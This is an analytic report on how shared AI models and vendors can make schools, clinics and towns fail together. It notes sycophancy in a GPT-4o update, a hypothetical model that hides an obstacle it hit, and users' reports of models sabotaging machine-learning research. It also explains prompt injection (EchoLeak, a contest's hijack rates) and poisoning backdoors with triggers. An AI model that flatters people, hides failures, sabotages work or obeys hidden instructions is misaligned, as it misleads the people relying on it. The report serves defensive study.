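On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic and flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It began to reverse the update three days later.

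That was quick, and it depended on very many people using one chatbot and comparing its replies online. In a school's essay-feedback tool, the same change might have appeared only as kinder comments, which few teachers would report as a fault. Such updates were also routine. Willison (2025) noted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the GPT-4o version in ChatGPT had gone through five major ones since its launch the previous May. OpenAI also sells developers dated versions of its models that do not change, and a product vendor using one would not have received the April update. The vendor still has to move to a newer version when OpenAI retires the old one, and then its customers get several months of changes on the same day.

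#### Five weeks of worse answers from Claude

A model's answers can also get worse when its developer has not changed the model. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models reduced the quality of some answers. The first began on 5 August and sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. Another put odd characters and broken code into replies, and the third made the system choose poorer wording more often.

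According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. Once a conversation had gone to the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too, so some users were affected repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual. The fault affected at most 0.18% of requests to the same model through Amazon's cloud.

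At the initial rate, a clinic whose app wrote 400 visit notes that August would have had about three sent to the wrong servers, and most of those would probably have been usable. No announcement would have helped the doctor explain a faulty note, because the clinic's vendor had changed nothing and Anthropic did not yet know of the fault.

Anthropic had much more information than the clinic and still took about a month to find the causes. Its own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users complained first, but their reports initially looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The company later admitted that the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to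 The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. It fixed the first fault on 4 September, according to the status notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025).

Some users had suspected that Anthropic was deliberately weakening the model to save computing power, which the company denied. In November 2026, an engineer, Pietro Schirano, complained that Claude models sabotaged machine learning research "at every stage", and other users reported similar trouble. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the company did not degrade such answers when it ran the model, but had limited some AI research skills when training its Fable 5.2 model. Even experts who use a model all day can notice that its answers have got worse without knowing whether the cause is a fault or a deliberate change,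 while a school secretary is more likely to suspect that she has phrased the question badly.

#### Better on average, worse at one thing

New versions of a model are usually improvements, and a vendor that refused every update would leave its customers with weaker models. But an update can improve a model overall and still harm customers who depend on something it now does less well. For example, a new version might do better at most office tasks but be less likely to mention an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file.

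An app with that habit could fail to open a patient's laboratory report, write the referral letter without it, and not mention the failure. The letter would look complete, so the doctor would notice the gap only if they remembered that the report existed.

The developer might reduce such omissions in its own products by adding instructions. The vendor of the clinic's app would first have to find out that it needed similar instructions, then write and test them.

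### Safeguards that stay in the developer's own chatbot

The ChatGPT or Claude that people use is a model plus many additions, such as standing instructions, web search, filters and warning messages. Product vendors usually connect to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it text and receive a reply. Some of the additions aren't included in the API. For instance, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in February 2024 Anthropic began a trial of a pop-up in its chatbot that directed election questions to a nonpartisan voting website. The company explained that it did not train the model often enough for it to have current information about particular elections. A town's assistant built on the same model had the same outdated information, but Anthropic's pop-up could not appear there.

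In early 2024, researchers and election officials tested five leading models through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. The Los Angeles Times article on the test, *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024), says that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots, but that other AI services rely on them.

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, using questions taken from common Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). One in three of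 Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A resident who trusted them could have lost the chance to vote and learned of the mistake only when trying to register.

The tools also gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A clerk who tested a town's assistant only in English before launch would not have seen the difference.

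NPR reported the findings in McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic's spokesperson told NPR that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had separately compared Claude's API and web replies and found them comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). That comparison was internal, and Anthropic raised only a possibility, so the cause is still unsettled.

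Both explanations point to a risk for towns. If Anthropic is right, an assistant built on the API starts without protections that the public chatbot has, and a vendor that fails to replace them exposes all its customers. If the nonprofit is right, those protections do little to prevent this kind of error, and residents can get wrong dates from either the public chatbot or an assistant built on the API. Anthropic also told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its own website to improve responses to people seeking voting advice, but those instructions do not carry over to other companies' products.

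A vendor can supply its own simple safeguard for election dates by having the assistant decline to state any deadline and link to the county election office instead. A clerk can check in a couple of minutes whether the assistant does this, but someone has to think of checking.

### Outages, withdrawals and bankruptcies

ChatGPT returned an unusual number of errors for 4 hours and 24 minutes on 25 November 2026, the day before Thanksgiving. On the East Coast, the errors lasted from 6:49 to 11:13 a.m., most of the working morning. They affected only some users of ordinary conversations, the workplace version of ChatGPT and the web version of Codex, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026).

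It was the second such incident that week. Two days earlier, conversations on paid plans had failed at a high rate for 49 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 30, 2026* (2026) reports that another fault disrupted the service for about 25 minutes on 30 November. OpenAI warned that some voice conversations might not be saved, so a user whose conversation had seemed normal could later have found no record of it.

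Interruptions like these do little harm to a town office if a clerk can still type the minutes by hand. The cause of an interruption may be harder to find. OpenAI's notice for 25 November listed parts of ChatGPT itself, and a product that uses the API could have kept working that morning or failed for an unrelated reason. When a cloud host fails, many apparently separate products stop together. A failure at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 disrupted both Canvas and the AI search service Perplexity for hours.

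#### A model switched off over a weekend

A developer may also withdraw a model. Techdirt reported that Anthropic shut off access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models late on Friday 12 June 2026, after the US government placed export controls on them. The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safety limits. Fable 5 had been on general sale for little more than a week, so few schools or clinics can have depended on it. A similar order against a model in use for a year would have left thousands of product vendors looking for a replacement over a weekend. Each would have had to rewrite and retest its instructions, because those that work well with one model may work badly with another.

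#### AllHere and the Los Angeles schools

The weakest company in the chain may be the product vendor. In early 2024 the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, introduced Ed, a chatbot meant to answer questions in several languages from pupils and parents about grades, tests and attendance. A small company, AllHere, built it under a $6 million contract. The district ended its dealings with AllHere about three months after the launch, having paid $3 million, according to Fortune (2026). AllHere had furloughed most of its employees, and the district turned the chatbot off, according to the Los Angeles Times article *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024).

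AllHere filed for bankruptcy that September, and two months later prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors. New York City, Atlanta and other large districts had also used its products, according to ABC News' *Founder of artificial intelligence company used by schools in Los Angeles*. According to LA School Report, the company had raised $12 million from investors and received much favourable press. A district that judged it by its reputation would therefore have had little warning.

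A backup chatbot would have helped even if it ran on the same model as Ed, because none of these problems came from a fault in a language model.

The collapse also raised questions about pupils' data that an ordinary outage does not. A whistleblower had alleged that AllHere mishandled the data, according to Education Week (2026), and by the time of the bankruptcy hearing the company had few people left who could answer for it. Los Angeles had lawyers and a technology department to pursue the matter. A small district that had paid for a year in advance would have had to seek repayment alongside the other creditors, and could have struggled to find anyone at the company to confirm that its pupils' records had been deleted.

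### From the most visible failures to the least

Outages are the easiest failures to see. On 25 November 2026, an outside tracker and OpenAI's status page recorded an outage in the same minute. When a vendor goes bankrupt or withdraws a model, the failure is almost as obvious once the product stops working, though the institution may get no warning.

Changes in behaviour come next, and how long they last varies widely. ChatGPT's flattery lasted three days before OpenAI began to reverse it, while the first of Claude's faults lasted a month. The difference was mainly due to how many users got the bad answers and how odd those answers looked. An institution has some chance of noticing a sudden change, because staff remember how the tool used to behave.

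Users cannot detect a missing safeguard by remembering how the product used to behave, because the product never had it. Someone could still find the gap by asking the product and the developer's own chatbot the same questions.

An error present in the model from the start is the hardest to see. The Epic Sepsis Model was in use for about three years before the Michigan results appeared, and the researchers had to compare scores with outcomes across 38,455 hospital stays to get them. A small hospital might need decades to accumulate that many stays, though a few dozen such hospitals could do so together in about a year.

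## How one attack can reach every customer of an AI vendor

An attacker doesn't have to break into a thousand networks to harm a thousand clinics if the clinics' AI products share a model, software or a vendor. Planting text where the shared model will read it, or corrupting the model's training data, may be enough. The attacker could also tamper with software that many product vendors build on, or steal the keys that one vendor holds to its customers' systems. In the best-documented cases, researchers attacked the models, and criminals attacked the software and the keys.

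### Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what a model reads

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a language model processes. The model receives the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the material it is meant to work on. Suppose a town clerk asks the model to summarise the morning's email, and a stranger's message contains a line telling it to leave out a contractor's deadline. If the model obeys, the clerk gets a summary with no sign that anything was left out.

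The best-known flaw of this kind was EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot send internal information out of the organisation, without anyone clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft finished repairing the flaw on its own servers in May and disclosed it on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so an attacker who found the flaw before it was repaired could have tried it on thousands of organisations.

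Customers could not have fixed EchoLeak themselves, and they may not be able to detect a similar attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it. The stolen information would have left from OpenAI's servers, so even a school that carefully monitored its own computers might have found no trace of the theft.

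#### Why one method works on many products

Two product vendors may write different instructions for the same model, but the model's tendency to follow instructions comes from training that both products share. An attacker can rent the model, practise attacks on it in private, and then use only those that work.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan with several model developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models during simulated work such as sorting email or fixing code. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging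 from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A rate of 0.5% means that about one in every 200 attempts succeeded, and attackers can reuse an attack that works. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks, those that had succeeded against the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. One template, with only a few words changed between uses, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. If 1,000 institutions used one product in the same way, an attack that worked half the time could succeed at about 500 of them.

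That is close to a worst case, because the contestants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for a single attempt. A real attacker also has to get the text in front of each institution's assistant. Email makes that easy, and a web page could make it even easier if many towns' assistants consulted it, as they might consult a state agency's guidance on permits.

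#### How well current models resist

The contest's models are now about a year old, and newer ones seem to resist better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of hidden instructions. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of such attacks in the company's own test, which means about one in 35 succeeded (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026). *FrontierBreach*, a test built around office tasks by the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it covers. These tests use different attacks, so their figures can't be used to rank the models against one another.

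The product around the model can matter more than the model's version. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which withstood all 200 attempted attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts without safeguards had been independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded in every case. The 78.6% figure therefore suggests that attacks almost never worked on some tasks but worked repeatedly on others. Customers who use the product for the same vulnerable task would be likely to fail together.

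An attacker gains little by hijacking an assistant that only drafts text. Vendors can also keep untrusted text away from an assistant. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. This makes the assistant less useful, since clerks often want help with those messages.

### Training-data poisoning: corrupting what a model learns from

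Developers train foundation models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. In training-data poisoning, an attacker plants documents that teach the model a hidden response to a particular word or phrase, called a trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find this backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Every product built on the model inherits the backdoor.

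*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, intended to make a model produce gibberish whenever it met the trigger.

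The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A lone attacker could write 250 web pages in an afternoon. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Zhang and colleagues (2024) had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1%, which for that model would have meant roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

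In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. One corrupted source could therefore put a backdoor in a model that a vendor fine-tunes on records from many clinics, though the backdoor would affect only that vendor's customers.

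These experiments are far from an attack on a real product. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that commercial models get afterwards, and earlier studies disagree. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened as the model trained on more clean text. Gibberish is also simple to teach, and nobody knows whether 250 documents could teach a model something subtle, such as leaving a particular drug out of a patient's medication list. The attacker's pages would also have to pass the developer's filters, and the trigger would have to appear in the text that clinics send to the model.

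Someone could also tamper with a finished model, for example by publishing an altered copy of an open model for vendors to download. That would reach only the customers of vendors who chose that copy, whereas a backdoor in a leading developer's training data could reach almost everyone. Only the developer could remove that backdoor, though a vendor that knew about it could switch to another model.

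### LiteLLM: a compromised component

Product vendors rarely write all their own software. Many use LiteLLM, a free library that lets a product connect to hundreds of models through the same code. Vendors' systems often download such libraries automatically from PyPI, a public repository of Python software.

On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attacker probably used stolen credentials to upload them directly, bypassing the project's normal release process. The project believes the theft began with Trivy, a security tool it used to scan its code. The altered versions searched the machines they were on for passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services and databases, and sent them to the attacker.

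The LiteLLM project puts the first upload at 10:39 UTC and says that PyPI blocked the files after about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an NHS Digital alert to British health organisations, puts the block at 13:38, nearly three hours after the upload. To be safe, LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the library before 16:00 without specifying a version to check their systems. The warning also covered companies that had never chosen LiteLLM but used another component that downloaded it.

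The short window was partly luck. The security company Trend Micro explains that a mistake in the malicious code made it keep launching copies of itself until the machine crashed, and that the theft could otherwise have continued unnoticed. The AI company FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the files to PyPI.

Version pinning also limited the damage. A vendor that "pins" a component sets its systems to use one particular version until somebody approves a newer one. LiteLLM's official packaged server pinned its components, so customers who ran it were safe. Users of the project's hosted service were safe too. As with SolarWinds, the companies in danger were those that installed the newest version immediately.

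The project has not said how many organisations installed the altered versions. One known victim, Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers, installed the library and later reported a breach, according to *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026). Mercor's customers had no say in whether it used the library. If the clinic's note-writing app had been built on one of the altered versions, the thieves could have stolen the vendor's database password and used it to take the notes of every clinic the vendor served.

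PyPI and the LiteLLM team deleted the files the same day. The team replaced its credentials, hired Google's Mandiant investigators and released a clean version on 30 March from a rebuilt release system. These steps did not disable the stolen keys. Each affected vendor had to find and replace its own keys, and its customers depended on it to do so thoroughly.

### Salesloft Drift: stolen keys to customers' accounts

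An AI product often needs access to a customer's other systems. When the customer approves the connection, the vendor receives an access token, a digital key that usually works without a password or a second login check. The vendor stores a token for each customer, so a thief who steals all of them can enter the connected systems of every customer by posing as the product.

Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, talks to potential buyers on a business's website and passes their details to other systems, including the customer database Salesforce. Google's investigators found that, from at least 8 to 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from businesses' Salesforce accounts (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that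 would open further systems. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The attack worked because hundreds of organisations had given the same company access tokens. Neither the chat agent's model nor Salesforce's own software was at fault. Each token's permissions and the speed at which the attacker could copy data limited the damage. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the Drift tokens for Salesforce, which closed that route for every customer at once.

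The attack was broader than Salesloft first indicated. Salesloft had initially suggested that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, two days after publishing its findings, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. Customers also had to search their own records for any passwords the attacker might have found.

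### Where the harm is observed and where it is inferred

| Attack | Access gained | Number reached | Who can close the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (EchoLeak) | Whatever the assistant can read, send or change | No known victims; over 10,000 businesses had adopted the product | The product vendor, for all customers at once; the model developer can make the model more resistant |
| Poisoned training data | Control over the model's response to a trigger | Experimental models only | The model developer; a product vendor can switch models |
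| Compromised component (LiteLLM) | Passwords and keys on the machines that installed it | No published total; Mercor is one known victim | The component's maintainers, then each affected vendor, which must replace its keys |
| Stolen vendor access (Drift) | Customers' data in connected systems | More than 700 organisations, potentially | The vendor and the connected platform; customers must then replace any exposed passwords |

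None of the four cases involved observed mass harm to towns, schools or clinics. The Drift theft was large-scale, but Drift is a sales tool, and the investigators describe the Salesforce accounts as corporate. Small institutions have suffered mass harm through ordinary software, as in the Kaseya attack. AI agents have also broken into hundreds of schools' print servers, but those agents belonged to the attacker and exploited a weakness in the schools' printing software.

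The danger to small institutions through their own AI products is therefore an inference, and the support for it is much stronger for some attacks than for others. It is strongest for stolen access, because an assistant that reads a school's email needs the same kind of token that Drift held, and a thief could use it without any new technique. A compromised component is nearly as plausible, since small institutions' vendors download the same free libraries as everyone else. The risk from prompt injection grows as institutions let their assistants do more without a person checking. The support is weakest for poisoning, because the researchers have not shown an attack working in a finished product.

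### How secure AI suppliers are

How often such attacks succeed will depend partly on how well AI suppliers protect themselves. The largest survey comes from Black Kite, which sells security ratings of suppliers and so has an interest in finding problems. Hinton describes its scan of 18,160 AI suppliers, published in November 2026. Of these, 34.2% appeared to have at least one critical unpatched flaw, and 9.8% appeared to have a flaw that attackers were known to have exploited somewhere. Nearly half of the suppliers with a recorded headcount had ten or fewer employees, so a school that buys AI because it lacks technical staff may be relying on a company that has nobody working on security.

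Black Kite scanned the companies from outside and mostly inferred flaws from the version numbers of their software. A supplier can repair a flaw without changing the version number, so Black Kite's research chief, Ferhat Dikbiyik, calls each result "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole". Black Kite tested directly for one flaw, Rapid Reset, which can knock a service offline but does not expose data. Version numbers suggested that 2,902 suppliers had it. Black Kite could not test 880 of them, and it confirmed the flaw at 963 and ruled it out at 1,059, so fewer than half of those it could test were exposed. Dikbiyik did not describe a similar test for the other flaws, so the true share of suppliers with a critical flaw could be well below a third.

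The scan also looked for employees' logins in collections of stolen passwords from the previous 90 days. It found some for 1.7% of suppliers with ten or fewer employees and for 60% of those with more than 1,000. Stolen logins therefore seem to be a routine problem for the large vendors that hold the most customers' keys. The figures don't show that a small supplier is safer, because larger companies have more computers to infect and Black Kite did not calculate a rate per employee. The scan found stolen logins for 19.9% of cloud service companies and 4.1% of companies that develop models and platforms.

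Black Kite also found 93 AI companies with a known exploited flaw in n8n, a tool that links AI products to other systems and stores the credentials it uses to connect them. An attacker who got into one of those companies through n8n could find credentials for its customers' accounts, a weakness similar to the one behind the Drift theft.

Other surveys count exposed systems without establishing who depends on them. The security company Censys found that the number of AI-related systems reachable from the internet grew by 63% in nine months (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI*). Researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI services, only 2% of which had a basic login barrier (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). The exposed systems may include both hobbyists' experiments and services that hold pupils' records.

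Customers can't easily find out which, because they can rarely see past their direct suppliers. A guest commentary for RUSI, the British research institute, adds that they may lack the bargaining power to check, and that each supplier can reasonably reply that it is only one part of the supply chain. A town clerk could ask the assistant's vendor whether it pins its components and where it keeps customers' tokens, but would have to take the answers on trust.

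## Whether using different models prevents failing together

A clinic could buy a second note-writing app built on another company's model, either to check the first or to keep in reserve. A state could encourage half its towns to use one model and half another. Both plans work best if the two models make different mistakes. Researchers have tested whether models do so by giving many of them the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

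### How often two models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, 349 models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

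Some wrong answers are more common than others, so models can share errors more often than random picking would predict. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline that accounts for how often other models choose the same wrong option on the same question. This correction helps researchers judge whether two models are unusually alike, but it is less useful to a clinic, because a second model would not catch an error that every model tends to make.

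Models had more errors in common if they shared a developer or an underlying design. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer raised the match rate by about 7 percentage points and a shared design by about 8. Accuracy also mattered, and on Helm it mattered more than the developer. Kim and colleagues' figures for Helm imply a match rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Buyers who choose the most accurate models are therefore also choosing models whose remaining mistakes are more alike.

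Two models with different brand names may not differ much. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

#### Results from 2026

Later studies point the same way. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers models used as judges to choose the better of two answers. On one standard test, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's own Gemini models, so using different companies did not reduce the correlation. Six leading judges had an average correlation of 0.44. By the variance formula given earlier, their six votes are worth 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.44), or about 1.9 independent votes.

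Pairing a leading model with an open one lowered the correlation to 0.07 on that test. But the leading models were also more accurate than the open ones, so a backup chosen because its mistakes differ most may also make more mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher average correlation, 0.77, between the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made when forecasting the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions. That figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Three models that answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

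A model's confidence isn't a reliable way to detect a shared mistake. In a small test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude were both highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, though there were only a dozen.

### Why accuracy can matter more than difference

A second model fails as a check when both models accept the same false statement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. If the models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

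p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The table applies the formula to invented error rates and two correlations from the study.

| Error rate of each model | Correlation | False statements that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 (average for different families) | 3.3% |
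| 10% | 0.36 (average for the same family) | 4.2% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

At these rates, switching to a different model family removes about a fifth of the shared errors, while keeping the same family but halving each model's error rate removes more than half of them.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of true and false statements. To compare pairs from the same family with mixed pairs, they used two methods of reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one method, both models accepted 9.8% of false statements when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With the other, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered a great deal, but knowing their families did little to predict which pairs would do well.

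The study also checks for errors without an answer key. It presents a statement and its opposite separately to both models, and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A town clerk could do the same by asking two assistants whether a certain shed needs a permit and, in a separate conversation, whether it is exempt. If both assistants say yes to both questions, the clerk can tell, without knowing the rule, that they share an error. The check can't catch two assistants that consistently give the same wrong answer.

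### Shared data and shared models

Researchers suspected before ChatGPT existed that AI systems built from the same components would fail together. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested this by dividing the rate at which every system failed the same person by the rate expected by chance. If two systems each fail 10% of people, both would fail the same person 1% of the time by chance. If both actually fail the same person 4% of the time, the score is 4.

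Sharing training data reliably raised the score in three fairness datasets. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, to the team's surprise, and the way developers adapted the model made a large difference. Training only a small add-on and leaving the model unchanged led to more uniform failures than fine-tuning the whole model. The experiments used CLIP and RoBERTa, which are small by today's standards, so they are weak evidence of how alike two current products would be, but they are a reason to ask what a product vendor has changed. Two vendors that only write different instructions for the same model are probably closer to the add-on case.

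*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines mathematically whether a developer with one set of data can train several accurate models that seldom all fail the same person. The answer depends on why a model fails. If the error comes from chance events during training, retraining can produce a model that gets the case right. But if the data contain nothing about people similar to the person being assessed, every model trained on that data may fail that person.

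If one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition and a developer trains a model on 1,000 randomly chosen records, the chance that none of them shows the condition is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Training ten models on the same records would not fill that gap, but using about 4,600 records would cut the chance of it to 1%. Real training sets are far larger, but public web text may still contain almost nothing about a county's own permit rules or a small language community's medical vocabulary. Models from two developers that both trained on web text could therefore have the same gap.

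### Four million applications to one hiring vendor

Most of this evidence comes from tests, because researchers rarely see what happens when one person encounters the same vendor's software at several institutions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It uses records of 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

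Applicants played short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to identify people who played like the client's current staff. Different positions usually had different models, but 12 of the games were always the same, and pymetrics reused a person's results for up to 330 days. An applicant's scores from several models could therefore all depend on the same game results.

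The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, which usually meant that no person would consider them. If every decision had been independent and made at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have been rejected for all four. Of the nearly 36,000 people who applied for four, 10% were rejected for all of them. The paper's headline figure is that 4% of those who applied for ten positions were rejected for all ten. That is also well above chance, but only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so the figure describes about 20 people.

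For comparison, the team used an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured callbacks instead of test results, so the shared vendor may not explain the whole difference. The team also could not tell whether the people who failed everywhere would have done the jobs well.

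The team had pymetrics score 939 applicants on 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But applicants would have had to apply for about 25 positions to reduce their risk of failing every one to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

A vendor's overall results can also mask disparities in individual cases. Across all positions in the study, every racial group's pass rate was at least four-fifths of the highest group's, which satisfies the usual American test for discrimination. But 10.6% of individual positions failed that test for Black applicants. Similarly, a medical tool's average across all clinics could look fine while the tool worked badly for one group of patients at some of them.

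Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with language models. Twenty firms hiring for the same kind of job each used a randomly chosen model to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the gap isn't all error, but the firms' decisions were clearly not independent even though they used different models.

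### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

All the harms described so far involve mistakes that institutions share. But Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when nothing unusual goes wrong and the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. The firms choose in random order, and the second can't hire the person the first has taken. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

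Suppose two school districts each need a teacher and there are three applicants, two equally good and one unsuitable. In this invented example, a district's own ranking puts the unsuitable applicant first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%. The algorithm puts that applicant first 5% of the time, second 45% and last 50%, so its first choice is much less likely to be unsuitable.

| What the districts use | Chance that each hires a good teacher | Good teachers hired per 100 rounds |
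|---|---|---|
| Both use their own rankings | 76% | 152 |
| One uses the algorithm, the other its own ranking | 86.5% with the algorithm, 73.4% without | 160 |
| Both use the algorithm | 75% | 150 |
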